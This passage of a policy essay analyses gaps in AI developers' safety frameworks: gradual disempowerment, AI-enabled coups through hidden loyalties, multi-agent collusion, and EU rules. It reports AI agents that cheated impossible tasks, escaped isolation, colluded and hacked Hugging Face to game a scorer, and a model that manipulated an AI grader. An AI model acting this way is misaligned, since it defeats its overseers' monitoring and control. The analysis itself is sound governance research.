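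Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that countries that held back would fall behind. These are good reasons to think resistance would be difficult, but they don't show that it would fail.

It is also unclear how much people's influence depends on institutions needing their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies try hard to please them. Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both examples come from societies that still need most of their citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the government. No society has managed without human labour, so historical examples can't settle the disagreement.

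People might also keep their influence by owning the companies that use AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a counterexample, since it lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. But because the aristocrats lost power to other people, their decline shows that ownership may not protect a particular group during rapid growth, without showing that everyone could lose power at once.

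The early steps of the argument are therefore more convincing than the last one. AI could well weaken workers' bargaining power and make governments less dependent on their citizens. But people would lose control permanently only if elections, protests, redistribution and regulation all failed for a long time in the most powerful countries. That could happen, but nobody has good evidence about how likely it is.

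### Is this a job for governments?

Google DeepMind researchers have argued that developers are poorly placed to deal with structural risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out ways to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches highly skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper leaves structural risks out of scope because each often needs its own solution and many require new norms or institutions. Dafoe, who had helped define structural risk six years earlier, co-wrote the paper.

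This position is reasonable because a developer can't rewrite the tax system or decide which public jobs people should keep, and most citizens would not want it to. Many of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest are for governments, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation in important industries.

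Yet governments are among the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to drift away from people's interests. A country that limited AI might also become poorer than its rivals, which would give it a reason to relax the limits. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see these limits mostly as stopgaps and want countries to coordinate them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also thought international action would be harder than domestic regulation, because no authority governs all countries.

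Governments may not be ready for the technical part of the work either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI. Most had made relatively good progress in setting up institutions, but they were weaker at technical evaluation, checking compliance and holding organisations accountable.

The same report recommends sustained monitoring for harms that build up slowly, and capability thresholds for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. Gradual disempowerment could fit both categories, because it might be slow at first and irreversible later. In that case, monitoring would help only if governments acted before the change became irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues list identifying such tipping points as an open research problem.

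### What developers could measure and publish

Developers may not be able to solve the problem, but they have information that governments need. Statistical agencies can track wages and employment, while a developer can see how people use its models. It could publish how often users ask for advice and how often they hand over the whole decision, or how much money its AI agents spend without a person approving each purchase. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude leads is one such measure, though it covers only one company's work.

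Sharma and colleagues published the instructions their models used to rate conversations, so other developers could run the same analysis on their own chatbots. They also recommend interviewing users, following them across several conversations and running randomised trials. They want future research to cover structural disempowerment too, in which AI narrows the choices available to people. However, publishing the study does not commit Anthropic to repeating it.

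Google has committed to reviewing its framework at least once a year and could add structural risk then, but that commitment doesn't require it to measure how its models affect employment or public institutions. Google also aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A slow loss of jobs or political influence probably wouldn't meet those conditions.

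A developer could set no threshold and still publish regular figures on how much work its models take over and how much money they spend unsupervised. Governments could compare these figures with employment and tax data and decide whether to act. Someone outside the company would need to check the figures, because a developer might understate them to avoid regulation or overstate them to impress customers.

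## Concentration of power, including in developers' own hands

People could lose influence over their institutions without anyone planning it, but a small group could also use AI to take power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a few people, or even one, could seize control of a country this way, including an established democracy. They think AI company leaders, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do it. Company leaders also decide which risks their safety frameworks list, and they could themselves be a source of this one.

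### How a few people could seize power

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the government running, and most other people have to go to work instead of striking. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues worry that a coup would need far fewer supporters once AI surpassed the best human experts in areas like weapons design, strategy and cyberattacks. They meant systems much more capable than any that existed in 2025.

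One danger is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader. Suppose an army trained its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which took priority. Human soldiers might refuse an illegal order to surround parliament, but the robots might carry it out. A similar problem would arise if a company replaced its engineers with AI systems that followed any legal instruction, because legal instructions can still help prepare a coup.

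A model could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users while secretly advancing someone else's interests. A chief executive could tell the company's AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and eventually the army would buy one. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues considered that deception basic and easy to discover. The training also took a lot of technical work, which would be hard to do in secret while people still ran the research.

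The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest models. Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers such a group could command by dividing the computing power that the largest AI company might have in 2030 by the amount a human brain uses, both in operations per second:

- low estimate: 10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million workers
- high estimate: 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion workers

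The range is very wide because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. The calculation also assumes that AI uses computing power as efficiently as people do. But even a million tireless experts would be a great advantage if nobody else had them.

The leading company might also pull far ahead of its rivals. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone will produce as much progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated as in the previous three years. In that case, a four-month lead would be like the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

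A company's leaders or a government's could exploit any of these dangers.

| Danger | How a developer's leaders could use it | How a government's leaders could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI workforce | Replace employees who might object or tell the press | Replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order |
| Hidden loyalties | Build them into models that the army or government later buys | Have officials insert them, especially if the state controls AI development |
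| Exclusive access | Keep the strongest models for themselves, perhaps on grounds of productivity | Demand access for national security, or merge rival projects into one |

The dangers also reinforce each other. A chief executive with a loyal AI workforce could use it to build hidden loyalties into AI models without any human seeing it, and outsiders with weaker models might not be able to find them.

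This is a plausible account of how a coup could happen, but it provides little evidence of how likely one is. A company's leader would usually need a large technical advantage, a government that relied on the company's models, and inspectors who missed what was wrong with those models. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They think the most plausible culprit would begin by seeking much less power. The motive could be personal ambition, ideology, or a belief that not seizing power would lead to a catastrophe.

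An attempt to seize power with AI could be dangerous even if it failed. One commenter in an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI this way would have to trust it with that power, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take over instead.

### What the frameworks say about insiders

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no risk category for people using AI to seize power. Even the Research Categories that OpenAI added in 2025 do not concern its own leaders or a government.

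In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google says that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, effectively address the risk of insiders misusing models that reach its misuse levels. Google therefore requires no further measures against insider misuse for now, though it is monitoring for future risks.

This makes sense for an ordinary employee who wants help with a nerve agent. It is much less reassuring about a senior executive, who would pass a background check and might be able to change the access restrictions. Google's conclusion also applies only to its levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. A model that excelled at political strategy or at designing military robots might not reach any of them.

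Google's rules leave another gap. When a model reaches one of the misuse levels, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it to outsiders, but not before using it internally. Google does review high-risk internal uses of models that reach its AI research and misalignment levels. Internal use matters more for this risk than release, because a leader who planned to misuse a model would probably want it before anyone else had it.

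Some of Google's security measures could still help. For models that reach its misuse levels, Google suggests dedicated insider-risk teams and a review of training data for signs of tampering, which might reveal an attempt to add a hidden loyalty. For models that accelerate AI research, it also suggests measures to prevent "unilateral access", so that no one can access the model's weights alone. But Google presents these as examples of what its security levels may include.

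Anthropic's written policy goes further. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy requires security against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against them "up to and including the CEO". Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Blockchain News reported that Anthropic also plans to keep comprehensive records of critical AI development work and use AI to search them for insider threats.

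In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they could be a useful check on its executives. But if the reports don't examine how executives use the models, even a careful reviewer might not address that use.

Concentration of power would fit OpenAI's five criteria fairly well. Davidson and colleagues describe plausible pathways to it, and the harm would be severe. The risk would also be net new, because a coup using an army of loyal robots was not possible in 2021. The harm might be irremediable too, since the new rulers could use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

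The main difficulty is measuring the risk. Developers could test a model's skill at strategy or weapons design, but the results would not show whether anyone intended to misuse the model, and a test for hidden loyalties might miss well-concealed ones. OpenAI could still make concentrated power a Research Category, as it did with other risks that it can't yet measure well.

A threshold for this risk would also need different safeguards. Most existing thresholds trigger limits on outsiders' access to a model, which could concentrate power further. A company would instead have to restrict its own leaders. It could add such a rule to an existing threshold, for instance by requiring two people to approve sensitive uses of any model that can automate AI research.

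### Rules for how models behave

Developers address concentrated power more directly in documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It explains that seizing power has historically required many people to cooperate, and that Claude should see itself as one of those who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues proposed similar rules in 2025, including some against helping anyone add hidden loyalties to a model.

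OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which in late 2025 ruled out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Models should help people make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. But OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the whole document, and a model faithful to a chief executive's intentions could be what Davidson and colleagues fear. Much would depend on whether the model gave priority to avoiding harm when those values conflicted.

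These rules have two practical weaknesses. First, models don't always follow them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Second, companies keep versions that rarely refuse requests, which they need for safety tests and research. Anthropic's constitution covers only its main, generally available models. A leader who wanted help with a coup could try one of the other versions.

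Usage policies can't fill this gap, because they are mainly rules for customers. OpenAI restricts the use of its products for political campaigns and lobbying, for example, but that rule does little to control what its own executives do with an unreleased model.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Usage restrictions can matter a lot when the customer is a government. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

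Both uses could help a leader seize or keep power. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse an order, and AI could search through millions of people's messages without the thousands of officials once needed for this. The department's position would have left the decision to the law, which may not forbid every dangerous use.

The department blacklisted the company. Anthropic later expanded its deal with the General Services Administration, another government agency, according to a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

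Davidson and colleagues recommend putting limits in government contracts because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. The dispute suggests that this protection is real but weak. Anthropic could refuse to change its terms, but the government could punish the company and buy from a rival with looser terms. Such limits would be much harder to avoid if every major developer had them or if Congress made them law.

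The dispute also raises the opposite worry, that a private company could decide how an elected government may defend the country. Many people would be uncomfortable with that even if they agreed with the company's decision this time. A company rule that stops a president from misusing AI can also give more power to the company's chief executive. This is a good reason for legislatures and courts to set the most important limits, but it doesn't mean that companies should supply whatever a government asks for in the meantime.

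### Sam Altman's two dangers

On 14 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that there were "two ways AI progress could go very badly": people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could become too concentrated. ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) quotes him as saying that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He also mentioned that one country or AI lab could become too powerful.

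In April, Altman (2026) had already discussed in *Our principles* whether a small group would hold power in the future. The first of those principles commits OpenAI to resisting concentrated control of AI, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reported that Altman repeated both warnings on a podcast in November.

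Yet most of the measures in Altman's September posts deal with the other danger, loss of human control. He described safety cases for large training runs and called for shared standards on "misalignment, monitoring, and safety". These could help keep a model under human control, but they don't determine which humans should control it. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) also reported his support for federal safety rules. Such rules could help with both dangers if they covered a company's internal use of its models.

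Altman also wrote that older safety frameworks focused mainly on finished models, and that companies now needed to look at what happens during development. The same argument applies to concentrated power, because a company's leaders can use a model months before the public can. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework when he wrote this, so it has an opportunity to add this risk to it.

Altman told the podcast that he thinks the world is better off with several competing AI efforts. Competition would make exclusive access less likely, but it might not last. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, so only a few organisations may be able to afford them. It warns that concentration of power could be the "default path". Davidson and colleagues think the risk would remain serious even with several equally capable companies, since the leaders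 of any one of them could misuse their position.

### How outsiders could check a developer

Davidson and colleagues recommend that independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties. The auditors could test a model in many situations, study its internal activity, and examine its training data and training code. The training data may be especially useful, because giving a model a hidden loyalty might require unusual training. An auditor who can only chat with the finished model would find a hidden loyalty much harder to detect.

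Auditors would also need good AI tools of their own, because a model borrowed from the company they were inspecting might have the same hidden loyalty and help conceal the evidence. This is one reason to worry about a single company getting far ahead, since nobody else would have models good enough to check its work. Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy from several suppliers for a similar reason, but note that this would achieve little if all the suppliers used the same underlying AI.

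Another proposal is to share access to powerful models more widely. But *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that concentrated power is a reason to distribute AI widely, while other risks are reasons to restrict it. For example, OpenAI decided to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber features. This restriction protects people from criminals, but it also leaves OpenAI and those testers with abilities that others don't have.

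As a compromise, Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies ideally share general abilities, such as planning and strategy, with the public. If that is too dangerous, companies should still share them with many of their own staff, auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches of government. Before companies widely release powerful cyber abilities, defenders should use those abilities to protect important systems, with several people watching how they do it. Weapons development should have substantial government oversight.

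Wider access seems sensible for strategic advice, because rivals with equally good advice could keep each other in check. It is a less convincing approach for biological weapons, because a second group that knew how to make a deadly virus would not protect anyone from the first. Close supervision is better in that case.

Someone also needs to monitor how a company uses its models internally. OpenAI already has much of the technology to do this. It said in November 2026 that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Business Today reported that when a model reached the live internet during training in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

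However, OpenAI built this system to catch misbehaving models, and its own employees receive the alerts. They might hesitate to investigate their chief executive, and an executive might be able to switch off the monitoring. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review its safety decisions and that a board committee may oversee them. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he returned within a week.

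Outside evaluators would be more independent. Anthropic wants them to have deep access to AI companies to assess whether the companies are keeping their safety commitments, and Altman has supported the idea for OpenAI, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go Very*. But if a company has no rule on how its executives use its models, evaluators who check the company against its commitments would have no violation to report.

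Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Outside evaluators could use that time to look for hidden loyalties before the new model could pass them on. If nobody from outside examined the model, the delay would do little to reduce this risk.

### Can a company's own document restrain its leaders?

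An obvious objection to covering these risks in a safety framework is that a company's leaders approve the framework and can change it. A policy document will not deter a leader who is willing to overthrow a government. Companies have already dropped commitments for much more ordinary reasons. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and OpenAI took persuasion off its list of risks.

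Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards. Their best reply is that most leaders don't start out planning a coup. A leader might consider one only after an unrestricted AI adviser suggested it, or after noticing how easy it would be. Ordinary safeguards, such as limits on who can use unrestricted models, could prevent that temptation.

They also argue that leaders have a selfish reason to support strong rules, because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is persuasive while several companies and countries are closely matched, but it would become much less persuasive to a leader who was clearly about to win.

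Published rules can also help people other than the leader. An engineer who refuses to disable a log is in a stronger position if the company has publicly promised to keep it. Customers can put the promise in their contracts, and evaluators can check whether the company is keeping it. If the company deletes the promise, everyone can see the change and ask why.

This works only if the rule is specific enough for someone to notice a violation. A promise to resist concentrated power is too vague, because a leader planning a coup could claim to be keeping it almost until the coup began. A company could instead promise that nobody, including the chief executive, will use an unrestricted model without leaving a record that outside evaluators can read and company staff can't erase.

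## Risks from many models acting together

Safety frameworks mostly deal with one model at a time. But AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, increasingly work alongside other agents, and a group may do things that one agent could not do alone. Even a company that strictly limits who can use its most powerful model may not know what thousands of copies of it will do together. Risk can also build up across the industry when many developers release similar models.

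### One model, one developer, one release

Google assesses a new frontier model against Google's capability levels before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier model release and applies safeguards to any model that has reached a threshold.

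Assessing models one at a time is practical because a company can test its own model and hold it back if necessary. It could never test every combination of models that customers might use. Just 20 models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

But the result of such an assessment usually doesn't depend on how many copies of the model will run at once or which other models they will interact with, though both could matter a great deal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of copies.

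### How groups of models fail

Hammond and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In conflict, they have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, they cooperate when people don't want them to, as when companies secretly agree to keep prices high.

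To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The copies then had to make way for an emergency vehicle, which meant pulling over to the right under the American rules and to the left under the Indian ones. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models. Each specialised model was following sensible rules, so testing either one alone might have found nothing wrong.

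Conflict can arise when agents share resources. In an experiment the report describes, Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents fish from the same lake, graze animals on the same pasture or manage industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested avoided a collapse only 54 per cent of the time. Making each agent more faithful to its user would not necessarily help, because the users may want different things.

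The best real-world evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. These algorithms were much simpler than today's models, and nobody had to instruct them to collude, because such systems can learn that high prices are profitable.

Collusion also threatens some safety measures. Developers often use one model to monitor another, which works only if the monitor doesn't help the other model hide its behaviour. A model may also behave differently when it expects another model to judge its work. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents describing ways to manipulate AI systems, then asked it to write film reviews that would get high scores. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when told the scorer was an AI, but never when told the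 scorer was human.

People can also combine models deliberately to get round their safeguards. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few safeguards each produced insecure code less than 3 per cent of the time when asked. Together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time, because the capable model did the parts that were too hard for the weaker one, and the weaker model did the parts that the capable one refused. The models came from Anthropic and Meta, so neither company would have discovered the problem by testing only its own model.

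Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating, but they think conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable of pursuing their goals.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger example of unwanted cooperation came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during routine tests of its models' cyber skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents worked together.

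OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

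Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the way OpenAI required. They began looking for a way to cheat, and found that other agents were doing the same. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, but OpenAI wasn't using the check they were trying to get past.

The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Agents set deadlines, gave one another the right to veto risky steps and eventually used digital signatures to prove who had sent a message. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

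The incident included miscoordination as well as collusion. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others only about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Agents also interfered with one another's work, and one accidentally impersonated another.

METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But the agents didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR examined, and METR could not easily tell how much of their coordination was useful rather than distracting.

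The investigation had important limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave the researchers free use of its models. The researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. METR warns that these copies made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive the agents' cooperation was. METR also couldn't rule out that the copies were misleading it, since other copies of the same model had joined in the attack.

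### What a test of one agent could have shown

OpenAI could have learned a lot by testing one agent. It could have measured how good the model was at hacking and whether it would cheat when given an impossible task. It could also have planted messages from an imaginary colleague to see whether the agent would follow improper instructions. The trouble began with a single agent, which was working alone and looking for a way to cheat before it set up the main message board.

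The test could not have shown how a real group would develop. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack once it began. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help other agents. According to METR, an OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain this inclination. A willingness to help other agents could therefore be dangerous in a large group, even if it is useful in an office assistant.

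A simple calculation shows why it matters whether agents share discoveries. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-billion chance of making all three. If 1,200 agents tried separately, the chance that any would succeed would be about one in a million.

If the 1,200 agents share what they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery:

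- chance that the group makes a particular discovery: 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ = about 70 per cent
- chance that it makes all three: 0.70³ = about 34 per cent

The real advantage would probably be smaller. The calculation assumes that the agents' successes are independent, but copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas and miss the same things. It also assumes that agents share everything, understand what they receive and don't waste time on false leads. But a company could test one agent a thousand times and still greatly underestimate what a group could do.

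Most of the agents were copies of a model meant only for research, so a test before release might also have come too late or never have happened. OpenAI's rules require some protections during development and internal use, but they have no category for what groups of agents do. OpenAI had already had a warning. According to METR's account of the incident, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

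OpenAI said it would review the incident under its Preparedness Framework and later cited the incident as a reason for rewriting the framework. The new version could require OpenAI to reassess a model when its agents start to cooperate without permission, even if no agent has reached a new level of hacking ability. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to ask whether copies of a model colluded.

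### How developers could test groups

Hammond and colleagues recommend testing whether groups of agents can manipulate people, collude or get round safeguards even when a single agent can't. They also suggest running larger simulations and studying how well the results match real use.

Researchers don't yet know which kinds of interaction between models are most dangerous, so they may test the wrong ones. Developers might also have to share unreleased models to find out how their agents behave together, and commercial secrecy makes that difficult. Governments could help arrange such tests.

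OpenAI could have tested for the behaviour in July despite the secrecy, since all or nearly all of the agents were its own. It could have run groups of one, ten and a hundred copies on the same tasks and compared their results. If the larger groups had done much better, OpenAI could have based the model's risk level on what the largest group could do. A company would need to do this before running thousands of copies for other purposes.

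Such tests would be expensive to run and analyze. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study this one incident. The tests could also be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so a company would have to be confident that it could contain a hundred cooperating agents before it created them.

Google partly accounts for the systems that people build with a model. Its testers add tools and extra computing power to find out what those systems will be able to do. Google also expects "systems of models integrated with workflows" to speed up AI research, but it bases a security level on this and doesn't require a test of how the models in such a system might behave together.

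OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement also involves many copies of a model, because it is based on a scenario in which every researcher at the company has an AI assistant. The threshold covers how much those assistants would help the researchers, but not what the assistants might do together.

### Ten developers and ten acceptable releases

Risks can also add up even when models never interact. When Google's assessors judge misuse risks, they may treat a rival's equally capable but less protected model as a reason to accept a release. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for everyone.

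Suppose ten developers are each about to release a model that could help someone carry out a severe attack. All ten models have safeguards, but a determined attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting past those on any one model. The attacker needs to succeed only once. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* models helps the attacker is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Models released | Chance that at least one helps the attacker | Percentage points added by the last model |
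|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 36.0% | 16.0 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 8.2 |
| 9 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 2.7 |

Now suppose each company will release its model if doing so adds no more than 3 percentage points to the risk. Each expects the other nine to release theirs, calculates that its own model would add 2.7 points, and releases it. All ten calculations are correct, but together the releases raise the risk from zero to 89 per cent.

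Google's rule refers to models that are already public, so it would prevent this outcome if every company followed it strictly. The first company to try to release a model would have to stop, because its model would add 20 points. But the rule would not prevent a gradual increase. If the companies released ten models one after another, each slightly more dangerous than the last and adding 2 points, every release would pass and the total would still rise by 20 points. The tenth model would have failed if it had come first, because it would have added all 20 points.

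Google's fixed baseline of a world without generative AI provides some protection against this, because the tenth model could still reach the critical level and need a safety case. Google considers rivals' models only later, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The example may also exaggerate the total risk. If all ten companies used similar safeguards, an attacker who failed against one would probably fail against the others. In the extreme case, the risk would stay at 20 per cent however many models there were, and the tenth would add nothing. But a new model can also add more risk than it would pose alone, as in Jones and colleagues' experiment, where two models were far more dangerous together.

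Google doesn't list other companies' models among the factors it may consider when it judges safeguards against misalignment or automated AI research. That is sensible, because a model that escapes Google's control is just as dangerous if a rival has a similar one. But for every kind of risk, Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if it protects its model weights at least as well as other companies protect those of similar models. A company could therefore use another's poor security to justify its own.

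### Would it help for one company to hold back?

Google could reply that one company holding back would achieve very little. In the example, a developer that cancelled its release would reduce the risk only from 89.3 to 86.6 per cent, and its customers could go to the other nine developers. Google makes a similar point about its recommended security levels, which it thinks will work only if the whole industry adopts them.

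This reply is strongest when a rival has published a model's weights. Anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, so an attacker would have little need for Google's version. It is weaker when the rival runs its model on its own servers, because the rival could later improve its safeguards or withdraw the model, and Google's release would then keep the ability available. Each release also becomes part of the next company's comparison, so a developer that relies on its rivals' low standards makes it easier for others to do the same.

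Restraint also looks more worthwhile if several companies join in. If five of the ten developers held back, the risk would fall from 89 to 67 per cent, a much larger drop than any one of them could achieve alone.

OpenAI's stricter rule lets it relax its safeguards only in response to a less protective rival. If all ten companies followed this rule, none could be the first to lower its standards. But if one company not bound by the rule had weaker safeguards, the others could lower theirs. The rule also forbids a meaningful increase in overall risk, but each of the ten companies could decide that its own small change would not cause one.

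Anthropic's two lists of commitments can have a similar effect, because Anthropic hasn't promised to act alone on the measures that most need cooperation. Its earlier promise about absolute risk would have avoided the problem in the example, but would also have put Anthropic at a disadvantage if nobody else had made the same promise.

A shared limit on total risk would deal with the problem more directly. To keep the combined risk in the example under 3 per cent, each of the ten developers would have to cut its safeguards' chance of failing from 20 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The developers would also need to agree on how to measure that chance, which nobody can yet do reliably, and to lower each company's share of the limit whenever another developer entered the market.

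## The risks that laws tell developers to assess

The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York specify which risks developers must assess. They don't set a shared limit for the total risk from developers' models, and developers may never agree on one. The risks listed in these laws resemble those in voluntary frameworks. The main differences concern manipulation, how much damage counts as catastrophic, and whether it matters who directs a cyberattack.

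### The European Union's four named risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale as other companies build on the model.

Companies can follow a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), to help them meet these duties. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The code names four risks.

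| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Attacks or accidents, for example because a model makes weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions |

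AI research automation is not a separate entry, but the Code mentions it as a possible cause of loss of control.

A company that follows the Code has to assess all four risks, even if it has no good way to measure one of them. It should be cautious about risks for which the data are too poor for a complete assessment. Under OpenAI's voluntary framework, a risk that OpenAI can't measure doesn't become a Tracked Category. Companies that follow the European Code therefore have to assess the risk from nuclear weapons, which OpenAI moved to its Research Categories.

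Early drafts of the list also included the infringement of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The final version doesn't name this as a separate risk, but it mentions fundamental rights in the entry on manipulation and includes them in the process for finding other risks.

### How developers should look for other risks

In this process, the developer starts with five broad types of risk and uses them to list candidate risks. The types are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples to consider, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm, concentration of power, and sexual images of people who did not consent. Voluntary frameworks leave out most of these examples.

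The developer then examines each candidate risk, which must meet all three parts of the Act's definition. The developer also considers whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities or reach, happens quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate harm. OpenAI's criteria require severe harm to be either immediate or irremediable, but a slow and reversible harm could still qualify under the Code.

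The developer must also consider what could cause the risk. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors, such as how many people use the model. One of the tendencies is collusion with other AI systems, so developers have reason to consider what groups of models might do. Finally, the developer decides which of the candidate risks are systemic and writes scenarios showing how each of those could happen.

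The sexual images that Grok produced spread quickly, and victims could not easily get them removed. But a developer might exclude this candidate risk by arguing that it isn't specific to the most capable models, because less advanced tools can make similar pictures.

Concentration of power is much harder to dismiss. The kind of coup Davidson and colleagues describe would require extremely capable models and only a few people, and it might be impossible to reverse. Samwald and colleagues also include senior management in their definition of insider threats. Still, each company applies the tests to its own models, and its leaders may be reluctant to conclude that they themselves are a systemic risk.

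### California's and New York's definitions

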